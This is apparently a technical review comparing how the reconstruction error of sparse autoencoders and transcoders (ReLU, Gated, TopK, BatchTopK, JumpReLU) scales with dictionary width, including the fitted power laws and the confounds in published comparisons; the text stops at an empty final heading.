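# How reconstruction error scales with width in ReLU, TopK, JumpReLU and transcoder dictionaries

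## The dictionaries compared, and what offset and exponent mean

A sparse dictionary is a small neural network that researchers train to re-express the internal activity of a larger one. A language model turns each token of text (a word or piece of a word) into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which each layer updates. The individual numbers are hard to interpret, so the dictionary approximates the vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers hope each direction stands for something a person can name. Each entry in the list is called a latent. It has an encoder vector, which detects a direction, and one or more decoder vectors, which it adds to the output when active. The number of latents is the dictionary's width, n.

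No dictionary in practical use reproduces its target exactly. The error falls as width grows, and several newer architectures reach a lower error than the original design at the same width. A better architecture might lower the error by the same proportion at every width, in which case a weaker one can match its error by being a fixed number of times wider. The better architecture's error might instead fall faster as width grows, in which case the gap keeps widening. A related claim is that transcoders, which approximate a layer's computation, are more faithful per latent than autoencoders, which reconstruct its activations. Both comparisons depend on exactly what each dictionary computes and how researchers measure its error.

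The reason to expect a sparse description is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a model represents many more concepts than its vectors have dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Under this hypothesis, the overlaps do little harm because only a few concepts are present in any one token. Individual neurons would then respond to mixtures of unrelated concepts, as researchers observe, and a dictionary much wider than the vector could in principle separate these concepts. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that a sparse and faithful decomposition would be useful even if the hypothesis is false.

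### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs an activation x, a vector of d numbers, from x itself. The encoder computes one number per latent, the pre-activation. An activation function σ sets most of these numbers to zero, and the decoder adds up the decoder vectors of the remaining latents, each multiplied by its activation:

z = Wx + β,  f = σ(z),  x̂ = Df + μ

W has one row per latent, D has one column per latent, and β and μ are biases. n is much larger than d. Some versions subtract μ from x before encoding, which is equivalent to changing β. The architectures differ in σ and in how training keeps f sparse.

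In the baseline version σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The second term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the activations times a coefficient λ. Researchers want to limit the number of active latents, but that number changes in jumps and gives no gradient to follow, so they penalize the sum instead. Halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. To prevent this, training holds each decoder vector at unit length.

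*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) drops the sparsity penalty. Its TopK function keeps the k largest pre-activations for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the loss is ‖x − x̂‖² plus a small auxiliary term that trains dead latents (those that have stopped activating) to predict the remaining error.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, instead gave each latent its own learned threshold θᵢ. Their JumpReLU function passes a pre-activation through unchanged if it exceeds the threshold and returns zero otherwise. The loss penalises the count of active latents directly:

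‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

To compare the three functions, suppose five latents have unit-length decoder vectors at right angles to one another, and a token gives them pre-activations of 2.0, 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4. Suppose also that the concepts represented by the first three latents are present in those amounts, but the fourth latent's concept is absent despite its pre-activation of 0.2.

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Latent 5 | Active latents | Squared error |
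|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 | | |
| ReLU | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 4 | 0.04 |
| ReLU, biases lowered by 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.12 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.36 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

ReLU keeps the spurious activation. Lowering the biases removes it but also reduces every remaining activation by 0.2, and the error triples. JumpReLU removes the spurious activation and leaves the others unchanged. TopK also leaves the values it keeps unchanged, but with k = 2 it discards a real latent because this token needs three. On a token that needed only one, it would usually keep a spurious second latent.

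The L1 penalty pushes a ReLU autoencoder toward the values in the second ReLU row. If a concept's true amount is c, the loss for its latent is (c − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = c − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, the best activations are exactly 1.8, 0.7 and 0.4. In an example from Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, the true amount is 1 and λ is 1, so the best activation is 1/2. Researchers call this systematic underestimate shrinkage. It occurs even when a perfect reconstruction is available, and it gets worse as λ rises and the dictionary becomes sparser.

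Shrinkage is only part of the baseline's problem. Gao and colleagues took trained autoencoders, froze the decoder and the choice of active latents, and re-optimised only the activations. As expected, the activations rose on average in ReLU autoencoders but not in TopK autoencoders. This closed only part of the gap in error between the two. "Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders", which introduces the Gated design described next, reports a similar test in which rescaling a baseline autoencoder's activations helped a little. Most of the remaining gap presumably comes from worse encoder and decoder directions, which later rescaling cannot fix.

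The Gated SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues splits the encoder's two jobs, deciding which latents are active and estimating how strongly. A latent's activation is

fᵢ = ReLU(mᵢ) if gᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise

The gate g and the magnitude m use the same encoder directions, with separate biases and a learned rescaling, so the design adds only two parameters per latent. The loss has three terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖ReLU(g)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂′‖²

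The penalty applies only to the gate, so it does not shrink the magnitudes. The third term is needed because a yes-or-no gate passes no gradient. It measures how well the rectified gate values alone can reconstruct x through a frozen copy of the decoder, giving x̂′, and this trains the gate to detect useful latents. With shared directions, a Gated encoder is mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder, so the two architectures can represent the same functions but are trained differently.

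Training a JumpReLU SAE takes a trick of its own. On a given token, a small change to a threshold alters nothing unless a pre-activation lies right at it, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Averaged over many tokens, though, the loss does vary smoothly with the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive its slope as

(average of 2θᵢ dᵢ·(x − x̂) over tokens with zᵢ = θᵢ, minus λ) × pᵢ(θᵢ)

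where dᵢ is the latent's decoder vector and pᵢ(θᵢ) is the density of its pre-activations at the threshold. They estimate this from the tokens that fall in a narrow window around the threshold. In effect, training raises a threshold when borderline activations reduce the error by less than λ and lowers it when they reduce it by more. λ is then the price of one active latent in units of squared error. The drawback is that nobody knows in advance how many active latents a given price will produce, and hitting a target takes several training runs or a modified penalty.

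In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) fix the total number of active latents in a batch but let the number per token vary. For a batch of B tokens, they keep the B·k largest activations across all tokens. In one of their dictionaries, some tokens used a single latent and others used more than 80. After training, they switch to one fixed threshold for all latents, so that a token's reconstruction does not depend on the other tokens in its batch. The threshold is the average, over batches, of the smallest activation kept. This makes the dictionary a JumpReLU SAE with a shared threshold.

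### Transcoders

The residual stream is the vector that passes from layer to layer in a transformer. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately, and both add their output to the stream. An SAE on the residual stream describes what the vector contains at one point, but not how the model computed it.

A per-layer transcoder reads an MLP's input x and predicts that MLP's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give it the same form as a ReLU autoencoder, with a different target in the loss:

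T(x) = D·ReLU(Wx + β) + μ,  loss = ‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The choice of target is separate from the choice of activation function, so a transcoder can use any of the functions above. A comparison that changes both, such as a TopK transcoder against a ReLU autoencoder, can't separate their effects.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, use TopK and add a linear skip connection:

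T(x) = D·TopK(Wx + β) + Sx + μ

Their reason is that, for a given set of active neurons, a ReLU MLP acts on its input as a linear map of relatively high rank, whereas k active latents can supply a map of rank at most k. The matrix S, which is initialized to zero, can take over the part of the computation that is the same linear map on every token. S adds d² parameters, as many as d/2 latents. In a model with d = 768, such as GPT-2 small, that equals 384 latents, which is small compared with a width of 32,768. But S acts on every token and is not included in the count of active latents, so a skip transcoder and a plain one with the same k are not equally sparse in every sense.

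A cross-layer transcoder spans the whole model. In the design that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed at Anthropic, a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With x(ℓ) for the input at layer ℓ and y(ℓ) for the MLP's output there,

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = the sum over all layers ℓ′ ≤ ℓ of D(ℓ′→ℓ) a(ℓ′)

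The loss is the sum of ‖y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ)‖² over layers plus a penalty λ·tanh(c·‖Dᵢ‖·aᵢ) for each latent, where ‖Dᵢ‖ is the norm of the latent's concatenated decoder vectors and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off, the penalty barely grows once a latent is strongly active, which makes it closer than L1 to a count of active latents. Replacing every MLP output in the model with its reconstruction gives what Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model.

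TopK versions also exist. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pool the latents of all L layers and, for each token, keep the L·k with the highest scores. A latent's score is its activation times ‖Dᵢ‖. Because the layers share one budget of L·k latents, harder layers can use more of them.

Equal width and sparsity do not give cross-layer and per-layer transcoders equal resources, because a cross-layer latent helps reconstruct its own layer and every later one. Zhuo and colleagues used 32,768 latents per layer on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, for a total width of about 1.18 million. Their transcoder has 360 active latents per token across the whole model, or 10 per layer on average. A first-layer latent has 36 decoder vectors and a last-layer latent has one, so the average is 18.5. Counting the encoder vector as well, a cross-layer latent has on average nearly ten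 times the parameters of a per-layer one. The last layer's reconstruction can use all 360 active latents, whereas a per-layer transcoder with the same total budget would have about 10.

### Measuring the error

Researchers report sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active per token. In a TopK dictionary, L0 equals k. Training dictionaries of the same width at several values of k or λ traces a sparsity–reconstruction frontier, the lowest error an architecture reaches at each L0.

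The usual measure of reconstruction is the normalised error, also called the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). With y for the target, ŷ for the reconstruction and ȳ for the average target,

normalised error = mean of ‖y − ŷ‖² / mean of ‖y − ȳ‖²

A perfect dictionary scores 0, and one that always outputs the average scores 1. For a cross-layer transcoder, Zhuo and colleagues compute the ratio at each layer and average the results.

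A second family of measures quantifies how much the reconstruction disturbs the model. The experimenter runs the model with the reconstruction in place of the original activation and records the increase in cross-entropy loss, the standard measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Some papers convert this to "loss recovered", a scale on which 0% is the loss after replacing the activation with zeros and 100% is the original loss. This scale can make a reconstruction look better than it is, because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder, with 16 million latents, scored 98.2% when substituted into GPT-4, but the resulting loss was what they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. It is safer to report the raw loss increase or the KL divergence, which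 measures how far the model's predicted probabilities move.

Reconstruction error and output fidelity can rank dictionaries differently, because normalised error weights every direction by its variance and the model may barely use some high-variance directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski (*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, 2026) kept only the most active neurons of an MLP in Gemma 3 4B and trained one linear correction on the result. This gave a lower KL divergence than transcoders but a substantially higher normalised error. Training the correction partly on KL divergence must have helped lower it, but the example still shows that neither measure can replace the other.

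Normalised errors are also hard to compare between transcoders and residual-stream SAEs, because the two have different targets and therefore different denominators. Paulo and colleagues note that adding the identity matrix to S turns a skip transcoder into a "residual stream transcoder", which predicts x + MLP(x) instead of MLP(x). The squared error stays the same, since x is added to both the prediction and the target, but the normalised error can change. If, for example, the MLP's output has a variance of 1 and the residual stream after it has a variance of 10, a normalised error of 0.30 on the first target becomes 0.03 on the second, with no improvement in the dictionary. Normalised errors are comparable between a transcoder and an SAE trained on the MLP's output, which share a target, although the SAE's task is easier because its input is also its target.

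### Offset, exponent and floor

At a fixed L0, the error of a family of dictionaries tends to follow a power law in width with a constant added:

error = A·n^(−b) + e

The exponent b sets how fast the error falls as the width n grows. The constant A sets the level of the error, and an offset is a difference in A between two architectures. The reducible error is A·n^(−b), and the error floor e is the part that greater width does not remove.

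Gao and colleagues found that including a floor substantially improved their fits. For TopK autoencoders on GPT-4, they fitted a joint law in width and k, which at fixed k reduces to the form above with b = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k. The exponent is about 0.16 at k = 32 and 0.22 at k = 128, so exponents are comparable only at the same L0. With an exponent of 0.16, doubling the width removes about a tenth of the reducible error, and halving that error takes roughly 76 times the width.

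Now take two architectures with the same b and e, and let the weaker have constant A1 and the stronger A2. They reach the same error when A1·n1^(−b) = A2·n2^(−b), which rearranges to

n1/n2 = (A1/A2)^(1/b)

The right-hand side does not contain n, so the weaker architecture needs the same multiple of the stronger one's width at any dictionary size. This multiple is the width multiplier. When b is small, error falls slowly with width, so even a small offset corresponds to a large multiplier. If the stronger architecture has 10% lower reducible error and b is 0.16, the multiplier is (1/0.9)^(6.25), or about 1.9. For the same 10% difference, it is about 1.6 at b = 0.22 and 1.2 at b = 0.5.

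If the exponents differ, the multiplier becomes

n1/n2 = (A1/A2)^(1/b1) · n2^(b2/b1 − 1)

and it changes with width. Suppose the stronger architecture starts with the same 10% advantage at 32,768 latents, but has an exponent of 0.18 against 0.16. The multiplier is 1.9 at that width, 3.0 at about a million latents and 4.2 at about 17 million. Over the same range its advantage in reducible error goes from 10% to about 21%. A difference of 0.02 in the exponent is therefore worth having at the largest widths, and easy to miss in a sweep that covers a factor of eight or so.

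The floor complicates both calculations. In Gao and colleagues' fit at k = 32, it is about 0.20 in normalised error. At 131,072 latents, the fit gives a reducible error of about 0.22, so the total is 0.42. An architecture with the same floor and 10% lower *total* error at that width would have 19% lower reducible error, and the multiplier would be nearly four instead of 1.9. If the floors differ, the architecture with the higher floor can never reach some of the errors that the other can, and no multiplier exists.

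The floor also flattens the slope. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the slope of the total error is b times the reducible share of the error. At that point the slope is about 0.085 instead of 0.16. An architecture with a lower A is closer to its floor at any given width, so its curve looks flatter even when b is the same. Fitting a straight line to total errors can therefore make a difference in offset look like a worse exponent.

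It is unclear whether the floor, e, is a real limit on reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues suggest that part of an activation may be unstructured noise. Error on that part would fall with an exponent close to zero, so it would look constant over the widths anyone can train. They also note that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct everything with k = 1, because it could have a latent for every possible direction. By that argument, e describes only the range of widths used in the fit and would not hold at arbitrary width.

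*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) measured how the test error of ordinary neural networks falls with the amount of training data. It found that better architectures improved the power law's offset (its intercept) but did not change its exponent. This is weak evidence about dictionaries, because the result concerns data rather than width and ordinary networks have no sparsity constraint. Gao and colleagues, however, reported steeper scaling for TopK than for ReLU.

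## Comparisons at a fixed width: ReLU, Gated, TopK and JumpReLU

Most of the evidence that one architecture reconstructs better than another comes from experiments at a single width. Researchers compare sparsity–reconstruction frontiers, measuring either reconstruction error or downstream loss, which is how much the model's loss increases when the reconstruction replaces the original activations.

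### The frontiers in the original papers

Gao and colleagues trained TopK, ReLU, Gated and ProLU autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. ProLU is an earlier activation function that, like JumpReLU, sets values below a learned threshold to zero, but it trains the threshold with a different approximate gradient. At 32,768 latents, TopK had a better frontier than ReLU and ProLU and was about level with Gated. At 131,072 latents, they plotted downstream loss instead of reconstruction error, and TopK beat all the others, including Gated. The change in measure is a more likely reason than the change in width for Gated falling behind TopK, because among dictionaries with an L0 of 128 and the same reconstruction error, the TopK ones raised the model's loss less.

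Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU with Gated and TopK on Gemma 2 9B, without a ReLU baseline. They trained dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on the residual stream, MLP output and attention output at layers 9, 20 and 31. Each dictionary was trained on 8 billion tokens, by which point the training curves had flattened. JumpReLU was consistently better than Gated on downstream loss, and it matched or slightly beat TopK. They call JumpReLU a "mild improvement" over existing methods.

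Part of the lead over Gated may come from a few latents that are active on over 10% of tokens. JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries contain more of these latents than Gated ones do. Such latents tend to be harder to interpret, but they never made up more than 0.06% of a dictionary, or about 80 latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that training JumpReLU to avoid them might move its frontier back toward Gated's.

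Bussmann and colleagues tested BatchTopK at L0 values of 16, 32 and 64. On GPT-2 small, with 12,288 latents, it had a lower error and a smaller loss increase than both TopK and JumpReLU. On Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents, it had a lower error than JumpReLU at all three L0 values, but a smaller loss increase only at 16.

In each of these papers, the proposed architecture came first or tied for first. All three present their frontiers as curves, so it is hard to tell how large the gaps are.

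### How large the gaps are

For *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 autoencoders of seven architectures with a single software library. The autoencoders had widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and L0 from 20 to 1,000, and were trained on residual-stream activations from Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. For *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) re-evaluated the ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries from this collection and tabulated their errors.

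The ReLU dictionaries often missed their intended L0. In the group that should have had 160 active latents, for example, the narrowest ReLU dictionary had 122. The table below therefore gives TopK's estimated error at the L0 that each ReLU dictionary reached, interpolated between the nearest TopK dictionaries on logarithmic axes. All of these dictionaries have 4,096 latents and reconstruct 768-dimensional activations of Pythia-160M. Errors are squared errors multiplied by 100.

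| L0 | ReLU error | TopK error (interpolated) | Reduction in error with TopK | Reduction in loss increase with TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 3.68 | 2.41 | 35% | 56% |
| 79 | 3.04 | 1.92 | 37% | 57% |
| 122 | 2.60 | 1.51 | 42% | 61% |
| 224 | 1.98 | 0.85 | 57% | 73% |
| 336 | 1.55 | 0.49 | 68% | 80% |

TopK's advantage is larger in downstream loss than in reconstruction error at every L0, as Gao and colleagues also found. Its percentage advantage in error grows with L0 because TopK's error approaches zero, while the absolute difference stays between about 1.1 and 1.3. The last two rows are less informative because reconstruction becomes easy as the number of active latents approaches the number of dimensions.

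On Gemma 2 2B the gap is smaller. At 4,096 latents, TopK's error is 20% lower than ReLU's at an L0 of 85 and 29% lower at an L0 of 293. At 65,536 latents, it is 26% lower at an L0 of 127.

These gaps correspond to large differences in width. On Gemma, the ReLU dictionary with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 127 has about the same error as the interpolated value for a TopK dictionary with 7,000 latents, so the width multiplier is about nine. On Pythia, the multiplier is more than 16. The widest ReLU dictionary there has an error of 2.68 with 59 active latents, while the narrowest TopK dictionary has a lower error, 2.50, with 40.

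The gap between JumpReLU and TopK is much smaller, and which has the lower error depends on the model. The next table uses the dictionaries with about 80 active latents. The last column compares JumpReLU's error with TopK's error interpolated to the same L0. "Live" is the share of latents that fired at least once on about 4 million tokens. The two models' errors are on different scales.

| Model | Width | JumpReLU: L0, error | JumpReLU live | TopK: L0, error | TopK live | JumpReLU error relative to TopK |
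|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 4,096 | 75, 1.98 | 88% | 80, 1.91 | 100% | +1% |
| Pythia-160M | 16,384 | 68, 1.85 | 51% | 80, 1.59 | 99% | +9% |
| Pythia-160M | 65,536 | 70, 1.71 | 24% | 80, 1.41 | 80% | +15% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 84, 2.004 | 100% | 80, 2.067 | 100% | −2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 86, 1.634 | 90% | 80, 1.664 | 99% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65,536 | 86, 1.418 | 67% | 80, 1.416 | 90% | +2% |

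On Gemma, TopK and JumpReLU errors are within about 2% of each other at every width. On Pythia, JumpReLU falls further behind as width grows, which dead latents explain better than a worse scaling exponent does. Only 24% of the latents in the widest JumpReLU dictionary are live, or about 15,900. The 16,384-latent TopK dictionary has about 16,300 live latents, and its error at the same L0 is only 2% lower. Most of the 15% gap therefore seems to come from dead JumpReLU latents, and a training recipe that kept them alive might remove it.

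The ranking of TopK and JumpReLU also changes with L0. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries on Pythia, JumpReLU's error is about 6% higher than TopK's at an L0 of 19 and about 20% lower at around 630. On Gemma at the same width, JumpReLU's lead grows from 2% at an L0 of 84 to 6% at 348.

The ranking can also depend on the measure. In the Pythia group with about 160 active latents, the narrowest JumpReLU dictionary has a slightly higher error than its TopK counterpart (1.34 against 1.30) but a smaller loss increase (0.116 against 0.125), even though it uses five fewer latents per token. Bussmann and colleagues saw a similar disagreement between measures when comparing JumpReLU with BatchTopK on Gemma.

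### Why ReLU autoencoders do worse

Shrinkage, the usual explanation for ReLU's higher error, appears to account for only part of its gap to TopK. In Gao and colleagues' refinement test, re-optimising the activation values narrowed the gap but did not close it. Refinement also lowered TopK's error and reduced downstream loss for both architectures. TopK's activations changed less than ReLU's, with some rising and others falling.

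A replication on synthetic data gave a different result. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a toy model that compresses 32 sparse features into 8 dimensions, and trained dictionaries of 128 latents on its activations. With about four latents active, the mean errors before refinement were 0.0143 for ReLU and 0.0106 for TopK. Refinement cut ReLU's error by 91% and TopK's by 65%. Applying these reductions to the means gives about 0.0013 for ReLU and 0.0037 for TopK, which puts ReLU ahead. Refinement also raised ReLU's activations by 22.5% on average and left TopK's average activation unchanged.

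So shrinkage could account for the entire gap at that sparsity in this toy model. But the toy model is probably too easy a test to overturn the result on GPT-2, because four freely adjustable activations can fit much of an 8-dimensional vector even if the latents are poorly chosen, while 32 or 128 activations can fit far less of a 768-dimensional one.

The refinement test holds the choice of active latents fixed, so it cannot correct a bad one. There is some evidence that bad choices are a large part of ReLU's problem. Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU autoencoder with a weak L1 penalty and keeping only its k largest activations at test time sometimes works better than reaching the same L0 with a stronger penalty.

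An experiment by Yin and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They replaced the ReLU in the released ReLU dictionaries with a trainable function, a ratio of two polynomials that all latents share, which adds 20 parameters in total. The new function starts identical to ReLU, and fine-tuning then adjusts it together with the encoder and decoder. Fine-tuning also replaces the L1 penalty with one that only keeps L0 near its original value.

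On a 4,096-latent Pythia dictionary with an L0 of 122, this lowered the error from 2.60 to 1.69. As a control, Yin and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning but kept the ReLU activation, and the error fell only to 2.54. Most of the improvement therefore required a different activation function, and removing the L1 penalty did little by itself, at least over a short run of about 20 million tokens.

The function that emerged has a steep jump near zero, much like JumpReLU's. A plausible reason is that ReLU involves a trade-off between removing spurious activations and preserving genuine ones, even without an L1 penalty, and a jump avoids this trade-off.

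At L0 values of about 40 and 80, this change closed roughly 80% of the gap in error between the ReLU and TopK dictionaries. The fine-tuning was brief and started from ReLU's own encoder and decoder, so the directions ReLU had learned were probably close to good ones, although the fine-tuning could have moved them as well.

The same procedure reduced error much less in architectures that already have a threshold. In the Pythia group with about 160 active latents, it lowered JumpReLU's error from 1.34 to 1.31 and TopK's from 1.30 to 1.24. Reshaping the activation function alone seems to offer little further improvement, at least at this width.

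### Who tuned the baselines

A gap between two frontiers may reflect unequal tuning effort rather than the architectures. Gao and colleagues tuned their baselines fairly thoroughly. For ReLU they tried four learning rates, five penalty coefficients and two schedules for resampling (re-initialising dead latents during training). For Gated they tried three learning rates and five coefficients. The baselines had about as many dead latents as TopK, or fewer, so dead latents do not explain TopK's lead over ReLU in that paper. Gao and colleagues also got consistent results on GPT-4, but were less confident in those runs.

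Rajamanoharan and colleagues used the same learning rate and batch size for every architecture. They also set the optimiser's momentum to zero for all of them, after an initial study in which lower momentum gave slightly better frontiers for JumpReLU, and they swept the width of the window JumpReLU uses to estimate its threshold gradients. They did give TopK the auxiliary loss for dead latents, and they checked that their faster, approximate version of TopK performed about as well as the exact one. JumpReLU's lead over TopK was slight, so a small advantage from tuning could account for it. Its lead over Gated was more consistent and is harder to explain this way.

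Bussmann and colleagues may have disadvantaged JumpReLU by training every dictionary on 1 billion tokens, an eighth of what Rajamanoharan and colleagues used, and at a learning rate about four times as high. Only tokens whose pre-activations fall very close to a JumpReLU threshold update it, so JumpReLU may need a longer run than BatchTopK, which has no thresholds to learn during training. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether these settings affected the results.

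The SAEBench dictionaries were trained on even fewer tokens, about 500 million, which might be why so many JumpReLU latents were dead on Pythia. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU dictionaries that were twice as wide on 16 times as many tokens and found few dead latents. But the two groups also used different models and definitions of a dead latent, so training length is only one possible cause.

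Published results for Gated autoencoders disagree in a similar way. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that comparisons of Gated and TopK differ in how they match width, measure fidelity and handle dead latents. It also notes that they report conflicting numbers of dead latents. Gao and colleagues found few dead latents in their Gated baselines. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, using the original Gated loss with resampling, found that about 40% of latents were dead at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. A modified penalty that weights each activation by the length of its decoder vector removed the need for resampling and gave a similar frontier.

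ReLU's deficit is too large to be easily explained by differences of this kind. The deficit appears in Gao and colleagues' well-tuned comparison, in SAEBench on two models, and in Bal's synthetic data. The ranking of Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU is much less certain. The gaps between them are often a few per cent, and they change with the model, the L0, the measure and the training recipe.

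### What a single width cannot show

A frontier is also weak evidence of whether the latents correspond to the concepts in the model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built a synthetic dataset from 50 known features, with 11 active on average, and limited dictionaries to an L0 of 5. A trained dictionary reached an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one built from the true features. The trained dictionary achieved the lower error by mixing features that tend to occur together into the same latent. When L0 is below the true number of active features, a frontier can therefore rank an incorrect dictionary above the correct one.

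Nobody knows how many features are truly active per token in a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated the number partly through sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can identify a labelled concept. In the dictionaries they trained on Gemma 2 2B, probing worked best at an L0 (the average number of active latents per token) of around 200. Many published dictionaries have an L0 below 100, and Bussmann and colleagues' comparison went only up to an L0 of 64.

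Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that JumpReLU and BatchTopK behaved alike at low L0, where both did poorly on probing, but that JumpReLU did much better at high L0. They suspect this is because each JumpReLU latent has its own threshold, whereas BatchTopK applies one cutoff to all latents, which may be too strict for some and too lenient for others. This might also help explain why JumpReLU overtakes TopK on reconstruction error at high L0 in the SAEBench dictionaries, although TopK, unlike BatchTopK, fixes the number of active latents for each token.

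Karvonen and colleagues likewise found that lower reconstruction error did not reliably lead to better results on their other tests. The clearest example was the Matryoshka autoencoder, a BatchTopK variant that trains nested portions of the dictionary to each reconstruct the activation on their own. It did slightly worse than other architectures on the error–sparsity frontier but did best on five of the eight SAEBench metrics, especially at L0 values between 40 and 200.

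The main limitation for studying scaling is that an experiment at one width gives only one error per architecture at a given L0, while the scaling law has three unknowns. TopK's 20% lower error at 4,096 latents on Gemma could come from a smaller constant A, a larger exponent b, a lower floor e, or some combination. The multipliers of about nine on Gemma and more than 16 on Pythia therefore apply only near the widths and L0 values that produced them.

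## Sweeps over width: does the exponent differ?

Distinguishing an offset from a difference in exponent requires dictionaries of several widths, trained on the same activations and compared at the same L0. The most direct evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who ran a sweep over four architectures and concluded that error falls faster with width for TopK than for ReLU.

### Four architectures at an L0 of 128

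Gao and colleagues plotted normalised error against width for ReLU, ProLU, Gated and TopK dictionaries, all at an L0 of 128. They describe the scaling laws as "steeper for TopK than ReLU" and say the gap between the two increases with scale, but they make no such claim about Gated or ProLU. They published the slopes only as a plot, without fitted exponents or error bars, so the size of the difference is unknown. The width axis has labels at 10,000 and 100,000 latents but not at 1,000 or a million, so the sweep covers between one and three orders of magnitude.

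The caption does not name the model, which was probably GPT-4. The plotted errors run from about 0.4 to 0.6, as in the GPT-4 comparison elsewhere in the paper, whereas the GPT-2 errors at the same L0 are below about 0.3. The plot also includes a version of ProLU that never reached an L0 above 25 on GPT-2. The frontier at 32,768 latents is in the same figure and has the same range of errors, so it probably comes from GPT-4 too, rather than GPT-2 small. This matters because Gao and colleagues were less confident in their GPT-4 comparisons than in their GPT-2 comparisons.

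Only TopK fixes its L0 in advance, so Gao and colleagues trained each of the other three at several penalty strengths and estimated the error at an L0 of 128 by linear interpolation between neighbouring dictionaries on logarithmic axes. Curves of error against L0 tend to bend downwards on such axes, so the interpolation slightly underestimates the baselines' error. Among the ReLU dictionaries on Pythia that Yin and colleagues tabulated, interpolating between L0 values of 79 and 224 predicts an error of 2.54 at 122, where the measured value is 2.60. An underestimate of 2% at one end of a 32-fold range of widths changes the slope by less than 0.01.

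ProLU and JumpReLU dictionaries work in the same way after training, but the ProLU dictionaries were trained with an L1 penalty instead of a direct penalty on the number of active latents. The ProLU curve is therefore weak evidence about JumpReLU dictionaries as researchers now train them.

### The joint law for TopK

The joint law that Gao and colleagues fitted to TopK dictionaries on GPT-4 is, in full,

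L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

L is the normalised error. The fitted coefficients are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. At a fixed k, A = exp(α + β_k ln k), b = −(β_n + γ ln k), and the second term is the error floor. The law holds only when k is much smaller than the activation's dimension.

The next table shows the errors the law predicts for three values of k. The last column gives the apparent exponent, which is the slope of a straight line through the total errors on log-log axes, ignoring the floor. The errors at a million latents are extrapolations, because that width is well beyond the range shown in the plot of the fit.

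| k | A | Exponent b | Floor e | Error at 32,768 latents | Error at 1,048,576 latents | Apparent exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.49 | 0.163 | 0.199 | 0.474 | 0.356 | 0.083 |
| 64 | 1.79 | 0.192 | 0.188 | 0.431 | 0.313 | 0.093 |
| 128 | 2.14 | 0.221 | 0.177 | 0.393 | 0.277 | 0.100 |

Because the exponent rises with k, a fair comparison needs the same L0 for both architectures, and that L0 must stay constant as width grows. If a TopK dictionary had 128 active latents at width 4,096 but 30% fewer at width 131,072, its apparent exponent over that range would be 0.109 instead of 0.125.

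At k = 32, the apparent exponent is only about half of b. Comparing one architecture's apparent exponent with another's exponent fitted with a floor can therefore suggest a difference that doesn't exist.

Exponents also depend on the model. Gao and colleagues report an exponent of about 0.26 for GPT-2 small and, within the GPT-4 family, lower exponents for larger models at k = 32. Exponents for different architectures can therefore be compared only if they were measured on the same model.

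### What a steeper curve could mean

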